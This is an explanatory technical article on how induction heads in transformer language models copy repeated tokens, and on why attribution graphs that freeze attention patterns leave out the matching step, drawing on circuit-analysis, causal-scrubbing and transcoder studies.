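# Induction heads and in-context copying as a test of frozen-attention explanations

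## Attention heads, features and attribution graphs

Induction heads are components of transformer language models that continue repeated sequences. They find where the current word occurred before and raise the probability of whatever followed it there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains how they do this in small models, so researchers can check newer explanation methods against a largely known answer. One such method is the attribution graph, which traces the steps from a prompt to a predicted word. It takes as given the model's attention pattern, which sets how much information the model draws from each position in the prompt. The graph therefore doesn't explain how the model finds the earlier occurrence, which is most of the mechanism in induction.

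### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector (the token's embedding) and runs the vectors through a stack of layers. It then multiplies the final vector at each position by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one.

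Between embedding and unembedding, each position has a vector called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers added. Attention layers, which move information between positions, alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which work on each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons.

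An attention layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel and each add their own output to the residual stream. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head has four learned matrices, and it uses three of them to compute a query, a key and a value at each position:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The query comes from the position that will receive information. Keys and values come from the positions that might supply it. The attention score for a pair of positions is the dot product of query and key:

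$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

(Most models also divide the score by a constant, which one can fold into $W_Q$, and they mix in information about position, so that a head can favour, say, the token just before the current one.) Softmax then turns the scores into the attention pattern, a set of weights over the current position and all earlier ones:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

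Finally the head takes the weighted sum of the values and multiplies it by its fourth matrix to get the output that it adds at position $i$:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

An attention score depends on only two positions, but softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, so each weight depends on every position in view. With three positions and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first position gets a weight of about 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each. If the second score rises to 2, the first weight falls to about 0.47, although the first score has not changed.

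The four matrices enter these equations only as two products, which Elhage and colleagues made the basis of their analysis. The QK circuit, $W_Q^\top W_K$, takes two residual-stream vectors and gives a score, so it determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head moves from the attended position to the current one. An OV circuit may copy, meaning that attention to a token raises that token's own logit, but it does not determine which token gets the attention.

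Elhage and colleagues justified studying the two circuits separately with a thought experiment in which a model is run twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second reuses those patterns instead of computing new ones. In a model that has only attention layers, and ignoring normalisation (a rescaling step before each layer), the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so they are a sum of separate contributions from each token. This isn't true of models with MLP layers, because MLP neurons are nonlinear even when the attention patterns are fixed. To extend the method to ordinary language models, researchers needed a different way to deal with the MLPs.

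### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Many neurons in an MLP layer fire on several unrelated kinds of text, which makes them hard to use as units for analysing the layer. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the model's activations that each stand for one recognisable property. Only a small fraction of features are active on any given token.

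Sparse autoencoders are small auxiliary networks that learn such directions from examples. An autoencoder of this kind encodes an activation vector $h$ as a much longer vector $z$, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from it:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $f$ typically sets negative numbers to zero. Training penalises errors in the reconstruction and too many active entries in $z$. Each entry of $z$ is one feature. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, the encoder vector, determines when it is active, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the decoder vector, is what it contributes to the reconstruction. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source library for this kind of work, reports that $z$ is usually at least 32 times as long as $h$. To label a feature,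 people read the texts on which it is most active and look at the tokens whose logits it raises.

A transcoder has the same equations and a different target: it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the idea because autoencoder features are awkward for tracing computation. If one feature sits before an MLP and another after it, the effect of the first on the second runs through all the neurons in between, and it changes from one input to the next. A transcoder stands in for those neurons. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same position is then

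$$a_s \,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

where $a_s$ is the earlier feature's activation, $d_s$ its decoder vector and $e_t$ the later feature's encoder vector. Only $a_s$ depends on the prompt. The dot product is a fixed property of the two features. Transcoders did not seem to lose anything in readability, at least on a small sample: when Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random features of each type from a 410-million-parameter model without knowing which was which, they found 41 of the transcoder's interpretable and 38 of the autoencoder's.

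*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a transcoder variant called the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A single feature can therefore replace a run of near-identical features in successive layers, which shortens the paths through the graph. In the graphs for one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders.

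It is now less clear whether attribution graphs need transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many of their features are close copies of single neurons. In late layers, such features make up over half of all activations. Earlier work on neurons had mostly looked at what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons add to the residual stream, and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Transcoders still do better on very specific patterns. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether the best-matching unit's strongest example contained the phrase. It did about three quarters of the time for transcoder features and almost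 never for neurons. These results don't bear on attention, since, as Ameisen and colleagues noted, one can build an attribution graph from neurons and leave the other steps unchanged, including the treatment of attention.

### Building a graph for one prompt

An attribution graph explains one prediction on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes the same procedure for open Qwen-3 models.

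The procedure first replaces every MLP layer with its transcoder. That alone gives a rather poor copy of the model. Even with the best cross-layer transcoder, the replacement for an 18-layer model matched the original's top prediction on only half of a set of moderately difficult test prompts. So the researchers add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the MLP's true output on this prompt and the transcoder's reconstruction. The patched model then reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly. Because the error terms guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

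The error terms appear in the graph as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced backward to an error node stops there. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled request for malware, Ameisen and colleagues found almost nothing but error nodes over the scrambled words and could not trace the source of the refusal.

The researchers then freeze the attention patterns and the denominators in the normalisation steps, holding them constant at their values from the original run. As a result, the path from one feature to the next involves only addition and multiplication by fixed matrices.

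The graph's nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the error nodes and the logits of the likeliest next tokens. An edge gives the direct effect of one node on another, meaning the effect that no other node carries. Suppose a source feature at position $j$ affects a target feature at position $i$ through a single head. Leaving out the normalisation constants, that route contributes

$$a_s \, A_{ij} \,\big(e_t \cdot W_O W_V\, d_s\big)$$

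The OV circuit appears here in full, but the QK circuit appears only as the recorded number $A_{ij}$. The complete edge is a sum over every route from source to target, whether directly along the residual stream, through one head, or through heads in several successive layers. One backward pass (the standard algorithm for gradients), started from the target's encoder vector, gives all the edges into that target. Hanna and Ameisen needed a minute or two per graph for a model with 14 billion parameters. Apart from constant bias terms, a feature's incoming edges sum to its input before the activation function.

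A raw graph can have millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute values of the edges and rescales them so that the edges into each node sum to one. Calling this matrix $M$, it adds up the strength of all paths of every length:

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

$B$ gives each node's influence on the logits, whether direct or through other nodes. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of that influence and the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. The graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar features by hand before drawing the diagrams that appear in papers. One such diagram shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed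 features that promote the matching initials, and those in turn feed features that promote "DAG".

A finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers can test by changing features in that model and measuring the effects. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is decent support for the graphs as a rough guide. However, the interventions also kept attention patterns fixed at their original values, so they could not reveal effects that work by changing where a head attends.

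Several groups have since reproduced the method. In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported sensible graphs on small open models but described them as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds in general. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that also takes images, again with frozen attention. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team moved over the past year from reverse-engineering whole models towards work with nearer-term uses in safety, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour and finding its causes.

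### Why the attention patterns stay fixed

A head's output is a product of attention weights and values. Both depend on the residual stream, so a feature can change the output through both at once. In a made-up case with one attended position, switching on a feature raises the attention weight from 0.2 to 0.8 and the value from 1 to 3, so the output rises from 0.2 to 2.4. The value's share of that rise is 0.4 if the value changes first and 1.6 if the weight changes first, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either order. The problem gets worse when many features act together, because their separate effects no longer add up to the total. A gradient would give a single number for each feature, but that number is accurate only for very small changes.

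If the weight is fixed at 0.8, as observed on the prompt, a feature that adds 2 to the value adds 1.6 to the output, regardless of order. The effects of different features add up, and an effect that passes through several heads is a longer product of constants. The same reasoning applies to the normalisation denominators. Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention so that each edge has one well-defined value and the edges into a feature fully account for its activity. They describe this as a division of the work that goes back to Elhage and colleagues, in which one first explains what a model does given its attention patterns and then separately explains the patterns. As a result, a graph accounts for what moved from one position to another but "not why the model moved that information", as their graph for a sentence about an "Aunt Sally" shows.

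## How two attention heads copy a repeated token

The "Aunt Sally" sentence can be shortened to five tokens, "Aunt Sally left . Aunt". A model that continues repeated sequences will give "Sally" a high probability as the next token, because "Sally" came after "Aunt" the first time. The usual circuit for this has two attention heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues worked out how the heads interact in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, which was small enough for them to read much of the mechanism from the weights.

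### A worked example

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At each position it attends one position back, and its OV circuit writes the token it finds there into the current position's residual stream. The vector at "Sally" then records both that the current token is "Sally" and that the previous token was "Aunt". These two facts lie in different directions, so a later head can read either one without the other. The previous-token head does this at every position, whether or not the text repeats, so the vector at "left" also records that "Sally" came before it.

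The induction head is in the later layer. At the last "Aunt", it computes its query from the current token. It computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at each position represents the token before it. The key at "Sally" therefore represents "Aunt" and matches the query, so the head attends to "Sally" and its OV circuit raises the logit of "Sally".

The word "Sally" does not affect the match. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) points out that the attended token is more or less irrelevant to an induction head's attention pattern, although it determines what the head copies. The same two heads can therefore continue sequences that never occurred in training.

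Some invented numbers make the two stages easier to compare. Suppose that the induction head's attention score from the last "Aunt" is 6 at "Sally" and 1 at each of the other four positions, including the last "Aunt" itself. Softmax then gives "Sally" a weight of

$$A_{5,2} = \frac{e^6}{e^6 + 4e^1} \approx \frac{403.4}{414.3} \approx 0.974$$

| Position | Token | Token before it | Score (invented) | Attention |
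| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Aunt | none | 1 | 0.007 |
| 2 | Sally | Aunt | 6 | 0.974 |
| 3 | left | Sally | 1 | 0.007 |
| 4 | . | left | 1 | 0.007 |
| 5 | Aunt | . | 1 | 0.007 |

Suppose also that the OV circuit has a copying strength of 5, meaning it would add 5 to a token's logit if the head gave that token all its attention. "Sally" then gains 0.974 × 5 ≈ 4.87 logits, which multiplies by about 130 its odds relative to a token that gains nothing.

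Without the previous-token head, the key at "Sally" no longer carries information about "Aunt", so the score there falls to 1, like the rest. Every position then gets an attention weight of 0.2. The OV circuit is unchanged, but it now adds only 1 logit to the correct word, "Sally", and 2 to "Aunt", because "Aunt" occupies two positions.

A gradient gives a poor estimate of this loss. At a weight of 0.974, the slope of the weight with respect to the score is 0.974 × 0.026, or about 0.026, so one unit of score changes the logit by about 0.13. The previous-token head supplied five units, so the gradient estimates a loss of 0.64 logits, while the true loss is 3.87. When the head puts nearly all its weight on one token, softmax is nearly flat, so the gradient attributes little to the token before it, even though the head's attention depended on that token. Elhage and colleagues suggested induction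 heads as a test case for gradient-based attribution for this reason.

Attention weights must sum to one even when the current token has not occurred before. In that case, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special token at the start of the text (which the five-token example leaves out). That token's value vector is small, so the head adds very little.

### K-composition

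The two heads are linked by K-composition, in which a later head computes its keys from an earlier head's output. In Q-composition, the later head computes its queries from that output, and in V-composition, its values. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes only what it moves. Two heads linked by V-composition act like a single head that carries information across two hops.

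One can see the role of K-composition by expanding the attention score. Write $e_j$ for the embedding of the token at position $j$, and $W_{OV}$ for the previous-token head's OV circuit. If this head attends entirely to the previous position, and one ignores the other heads in its layer, the residual stream after it is

$$x_j \approx e_j + W_{OV}\, e_{j-1}$$

The induction head's score is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, where $W_{QK}$ is its QK circuit. Both $x_i$ and $x_j$ are now sums of two parts, so the score has four terms:

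$$s_{ij} \approx e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j \;+\; e_i^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}\, e_{j-1} \;+\; e_{i-1}^\top W_{OV}^\top W_{QK}\, e_j \;+\; e_{i-1}^\top W_{OV}^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}\, e_{j-1}$$

Induction comes from the term $e_i^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}\, e_{j-1}$, which compares the current token with the token *before* the attended position. In the example, $i$ is the last "Aunt" and $j$ is "Sally", so this term compares "Aunt" with "Aunt".

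Elhage and colleagues write the same term as

$$\text{Id} \otimes A^{h_{-1}} \otimes W$$

The symbol $\otimes$ separates the movement of information from the comparison. The identity, $\text{Id}$, means that the query uses the current position's token. The previous-token head's attention pattern, $A^{h_{-1}}$, means that the key uses the token one position back. The matrix $W = W_E^\top W_{QK} W_{OV} W_E$ gives the score for each pair of tokens, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix.

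For the circuit to work, $W$ has to give high scores to pairs of identical tokens, whatever the tokens are. Elhage and colleagues checked this using the matrix's eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Mostly positive eigenvalues suggest that tokens tend to score well against themselves in $W$ and to raise their own logits in the OV circuit. All the induction heads in the two-layer model had strongly positive eigenvalues in both. This is strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

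The induction heads also attended to the right places on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where patterns in ordinary English could not help the model.

The real model was slightly more complicated than the minimal circuit. A corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, which would let them match on more than one token. The first published analysis suggested that the induction heads depended on only one head in the first layer, because the code behind the original diagram had a bug.

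### Why one attention layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, a head computes its keys from the token embeddings, since no earlier head has written anything. The attention score from the last "Aunt" to "Sally" then depends only on those two tokens and perhaps their positions, so it would be the same if the text began "Uncle Sally left". Olsson and colleagues say this is why an induction head needs an earlier head. Its attention to a position must depend on the preceding token, but that position contains no information about the preceding token until another component adds it.

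One-layer models do copy, but they rely on general knowledge of which words go together. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer model were copying heads, which attend to earlier tokens that would plausibly follow the current one. Such a head could learn in training that "Sally" plausibly follows "Aunt", and then promote "Sally" after "Aunt" whenever "Sally" appears earlier in the text, but it could not learn from the prompt alone that an unfamiliar name follows "Aunt". The nearest thing to induction they found in one layer relies on a quirk of tokenisation. " Ralph" with a space in front is one token, while "Ralph" without a space is two, "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph", which is also a rule the model learned about particular tokens.

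Olsson and colleagues tested the explanation by building the missing shift into the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position with the key one position earlier:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

Each head has a learned parameter $\alpha$, which $\sigma$ maps to a value between 0 and 1. A head with $\sigma(\alpha)$ near 0 has shifted keys without relying on another head.

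The experiment measured in-context learning, which here means that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than tokens near the start. It compared the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Ordinary one-layer models never predicted the 500th token much better than the 50th. One-layer models with smeared keys did, and deeper models with smeared keys reached this ability earlier in training than their ordinary counterparts. This is decent evidence that small models need the shifted key, but weaker evidence about large ones, which may also have other mechanisms.

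### Five steps, and two jobs

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, divide the circuit into five steps:

1. The first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token into the current position's residual stream.
3. The second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the residual stream.
4. It matches the query to a key that represents the same thing.
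5. It copies the value to the output.

The match consists of steps 1, 2 and 4, plus the part of step 3 that concerns queries and keys. The copy consists of step 5 and the part of step 3 that concerns values. Attribution graphs freeze the induction head's attention pattern, which keeps the copy but replaces the match with its result.

Singh and colleagues showed that a model also learns matching and copying separately. They trained two-layer attention-only models on images instead of text. Each prompt had two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The model had to give that character's label. The labels changed at random from prompt to prompt, so memorising them did not help. To isolate one part of the circuit, the researchers held the other parts at their ideal values throughout training, which they call clamping. Increasing the number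 of character classes made the model learn matching more slowly but did not affect copying. When they increased the number of labels, copying became much harder to learn, while matching developed as quickly as before.

The trained models had many more heads doing this than they needed. All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour. Removing any one of them made almost no difference, except for the strongest, whose removal lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. With the other seven switched off, the strongest head still solved about 98% of the prompts. The first layer likewise had three previous-token heads, and their connections to the induction heads were many-to-many. Models trained with a single active head in the second layer all learned the task, but more slowly, so the extra heads may mainly speed up learning.

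The smallest working circuit has two heads, but a trained model may have several heads in each role. Singh and colleagues warn against relying only on removing heads one at a time, because a head can look useless if other heads can do its job.

### Scoring heads by their behaviour

Reading a circuit from the weights is much harder in a large model with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Using random tokens excludes heads that succeed merely by attending to plausible words.

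The test for prefix matching uses a sequence of 25 random tokens, excluding very common and very rare ones, repeated four times after a start token. The score is the average attention weight from each token to the tokens that directly followed its earlier occurrences. In the worked example, the corresponding weight at the last "Aunt" is 0.974.

The copying score is based on a head's direct effect on the logits over a sequence of 25 random tokens. Subtracting the average effect and setting negative numbers to zero leaves only the increases. The score is the share of the total increase, across the tokens in the sequence, that goes to the token the head is attending to, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. One head from a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, chosen as an example of literal copying, scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. In small attention-only models, both scores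 agree well with the eigenvalue measures.

The researchers then followed the scores through the training of 34 models. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared fairly abruptly, between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and in-context learning improved sharply in the same period. Individual predictions changed as expected. On the first page of a Harry Potter novel, one model became much better at completing "Dursleys" and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" up to that point in the text.

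From this and other evidence, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argued that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in models of any size. The evidence was strong for small attention-only models, where removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models with MLPs, the evidence that induction heads were responsible for most of it was correlational, and other kinds of composition might have developed at the same time as the induction heads.

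In the removal experiments behind the main results, the researchers removed a head and forced later heads to keep their attention patterns from an unaltered run. The removal could then change what later heads moved, but not where they attended. This is a reasonable way to test an induction head that acts directly on the logits, but it would hide the main contribution of a previous-token head, which is to change where the induction head attends.

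### Matching first and shifting afterwards

A head can get high scores without using shifted keys. Olsson and colleagues reported evidence of a different method in GPT-2. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so positions are part of the residual stream and heads can copy them like any other information.

In this version of the worked example, an earlier head at the last "Aunt" would attend to the previous copy of the same token, at position 1. Its OV circuit would copy the vector for "position 1" into the residual stream at the last "Aunt". The induction head's query would then turn "position 1" into "position 2", which matches the key at "Sally".

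Moving a position forward by one can be a simple matrix multiplication. If part of the position vector encodes position $p$ as a point on a circle, then a rotation by a fixed angle $\omega$ gives the next position:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega & -\sin\omega\\ \sin\omega & \cos\omega\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega p\\ \sin\omega p\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega(p+1)\\ \sin\omega(p+1)\end{pmatrix}$$

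The same matrix works for every $p$, so the induction head's weights can include it.

This is Q-composition, because the earlier head's output enters through the query. The earlier head finds the match and the induction head makes the shift, whereas in the K-composition circuit the earlier head shifts every token forward by one place and the induction head finds the match. Here the keys need to contain only their own positions, so the circuit has no previous-token head.

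The method requires positional information in the residual stream. The small models that Elhage and colleagues studied add this information only to queries and keys, and models with the popular rotary encoding also keep it out of the residual stream. Behavioural scores can't distinguish the two methods. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum used their criterion to find likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, including one in layer 21 of the largest GPT-2. This shows what the head does on repeated text, but not whether it uses tokens or positions to find its target.

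### Replacing everything that should not matter

Even when a head uses K-composition, the minimal circuit may describe only part of its input. Causal scrubbing measures how much this description leaves out. Researchers start with a hypothesis about which inputs to a component matter, then replace all the other inputs with activations from an unrelated text and see how much worse the model predicts. If the hypothesis is right, the predictions should not get worse.

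The method's developers applied it to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They used attention patterns to identify two induction heads in the second layer and one previous-token head in the first. The test used web text, but only predictions right after tokens for which the rule "expect whatever followed this token earlier in the text" does better on average than word-pair frequencies. They did not check whether the rule was useful for each individual prediction.

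On these predictions the intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the two induction heads received input from an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. The difference of 0.053 is what the researchers wanted to explain. A hypothesis that brings the loss all the way back to 0.160 recovers 100%, and one that does no better than the unrelated text recovers 0%. (Values outside this range are possible, so the figure is not strictly a fraction.)

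The researchers began with the standard account, in which the queries and values come only from token embeddings and the keys come only from the previous-token head. They tested the keys strictly, letting through only what the head copied from the immediately preceding position and taking its attention pattern from the unrelated text. Then they refined the hypothesis in several rounds. The table gives the share of the loss difference that each version recovered when they applied it to one kind of input and to all three together.

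| Hypothesis about the induction heads' inputs | Query | Key | Value | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard two-head account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Let four first-layer heads run normally for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
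| Instead, treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Add exceptions in the previous-token head's attention | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account recovers only 35%. This joint figure is low partly because the errors compound. The product of the separate figures, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, is about 0.36, and the other rows are also close to the products of their separate figures. The result did not surprise the researchers much. They had asked some of the people who first described induction heads to guess it, and the guesses were in roughly the right range.

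The first refinement took into account that first-layer heads often attend to the current token itself. Each of these heads adds a transformed version of that token to the residual stream, and the induction heads can read these versions as well as the plain embedding. In the example, the query at the last "Aunt" still comes from "Aunt", but from several encodings of it at once. The attention patterns in this test came from another text, so the 62% does not depend on the first-layer heads adapting their attention to the current text.

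The next refinement allowed longer matches. If a text contains "my Aunt Sally" and later "my Aunt", two tokens match instead of one, and a head that uses both can predict "Sally" on stronger evidence. Queries and keys could detect such matches by drawing on the current token and the two before it. The researchers tried various sets of positions, and these three were the smallest set that captured nearly all of the gain.

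Much of the remaining gap came from first-layer heads whose attention does depend on the text. Three of them often attend to every copy of the current token, so their patterns differ between texts, and swapping in a pattern from another text hurts performance a lot. But all copies of a token have the same embedding in the first layer, so attending to any of them produces the same output. Letting these heads and the previous-token head run normally recovered 91%, but this is a rather vague hypothesis. Replacing the three heads with versions that always attend to the current token recovered 86%, and is a much more definite hypothesis about what they contribute.

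The last refinement concerned the previous-token head, which does not always attend to the previous token. For instance, the model's tokeniser splits the curly apostrophe in "I've" into two tokens, and from "ve" the head skips both and attends to "I". It also behaves unusually after "a" and "an", and at "to" and full stops. The researchers sorted positions into typical and atypical groups and swapped attention patterns only within each group, which brought the total to 89%.

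The 35% does not refute the two-head circuit, since the later hypotheses keep its outline and add inputs to it. The original account of the values was nearly right. Almost all the corrections concern queries and keys, so the simple explanation is weakest on how tokens are matched, which frozen attention also leaves out. These results come from one small model without MLPs, on tokens that favour induction, and the recovered shares of the loss are lower over all tokens. The heads probably also do things other than induction, so some of the missing loss may be unrelated to copying.

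### Circuits that pass through an MLP

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied a two-layer transformer with MLPs. They trained it on sequences from Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own transition probabilities. When the training data included more than about 94 chains, the model learned to predict sequences from chains it had never seen. Its second attention layer attended to all the states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state, and averaged them. If B had followed A twice and C had followed A once, the model would give B a probability of roughly two thirds after the next A.

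To trace the circuit, the researchers took one connection at a time, replaced what it carried with its average, and measured the change in the prediction. The queries, keys and values for this matching step ran mainly through the MLP in the first layer. Induction does not require that, and a simplified attention-only version of the model learned the same task. In that version, the match reduces to

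$$s_{ij} = \beta \sum_{m<j} A^{(1)}_{jm}\, [t_m = t_i]$$

where $A^{(1)}$ is the first layer's attention pattern and the bracket is 1 if the tokens at positions $m$ and $i$ are the same and 0 otherwise. This is the K-composition term with a single number, $\beta$, for the strength of the match. The invented scores in the worked example correspond to $\beta = 5$ and a perfect previous-token head, because softmax ignores a constant that one adds to every score. The formula also helps to explain why induction heads form abruptly. A larger $\beta$ is of little use until the first layer attends to the previous token, and the reverse is also true. According to Gibson and colleagues, weak statistical biases in the data slowly push both in the right direction, and then the loss drops suddenly.

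The route through the MLP makes the circuit harder to read from the weights. The eigenvalue test multiplies the two heads' matrices together, which assumes that the previous-token head's output reaches the second head's keys directly. If most of that output passes through a nonlinear layer first, the product will miss most of the connection, and one must also explain how the MLP changes the output. It is hard to judge from a model with ten possible tokens how often this happens in language models.

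The same experiments show that a model can have a previous-token head without performing induction. When the training data contained fewer chains, the model memorised them and used the prompt only to identify which chain it came from. Its first layer could still attend to the previous state, but its second layer spread its attention widely instead of picking out matching states.

### High scores without much effect

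Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested whether stronger induction heads make a model better at learning from its prompt. They trained models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, some on ordinary text only. For the others, they mixed in snippets of 20 random tokens, each followed by the same tokens in the same order, in reverse, or in an order that varied from snippet to snippet. The snippets were frequent at first and became rarer during training. At each size, all models used the same amount of computation.

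At the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear about two or three layers earlier. At 1 billion parameters, however, the model trained on ordinary text had the earliest clear peaks in induction scores. The snippets made no consistent difference on standard benchmarks with a few solved examples in the prompt, where the largest models averaged 24.2 with ordinary text and 24.3 with the best mixture. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the largest model trained on ordinary text did clearly better.

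The researchers then removed the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer and measured performance on the simpler tasks again. Performance fell by 22.6%, 14.6% and 19.5% in the ordinary-text models, from smallest to largest, and by 4.9%, 10.3% and 14.5% in the models trained on same-order copies. Removing the same number of random heads did less harm in all twelve comparisons, so the scores do partly indicate which heads are important. They are a poor guide to how much a model depends on its induction heads, because at the smaller sizes, the models with the earlier heads lost less when those heads were removed. The individual percentages are noisy, though. Removing random heads from the smallest ordinary-text model improved its performance by 17%.

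Sabry and Belz think that the snippets probably created several induction heads that could compensate for one another. That would fit the image models of Singh and colleagues, where the remaining heads compensated when the strongest was removed. If so, a small drop after removal would not show that the heads were unused. Switching off all the induction heads except one, as Singh and colleagues did, would help to settle this. The snippets also replaced some ordinary text, and the models trained on them predicted ordinary text less well at every size, which may explain part of the difference on the simpler tasks.

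## What a frozen-attention graph shows when a model copies

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". In the attribution graph for that prediction, edges run from features at the "Sally" token to "say Sally" features at the final "Aunt", which raise the logit of "Sally". Other edges run directly to the logit. The graph correctly shows that the model moved "Sally" from one position to the other, but it doesn't show why the model took the word at that position rather than, for example, "visiting" or "sad".

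Elhage and colleagues had explained in 2021 that the head in their two-layer model attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" comes just before it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore wrote that one might see their own result as "a kind of regression". But the older analysis needed a model without MLPs, and causal scrubbing later showed that it described the match only roughly. The frozen-attention graph works on a commercial model, but it does not explain the match at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the two approaches as complementary, because circuit analysis explicitly identifies the mechanism behind a behaviour.

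The same gap may affect graphs that look more informative. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" has very little influence on the answer, "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly acts by changing attention patterns. That would fit something like induction, where a head matches the "N" at the end of the prompt with "National" and attends to the word after it, but the graph can't confirm this. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question had edges from the right option but didn't show how the model had picked it.

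### How the match drops out of the formula

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write out the part of an edge that attention carries between features in neighbouring layers:

$$E_{s \to t} = \sum_{h} a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\big)\, A^h_{ij}$$

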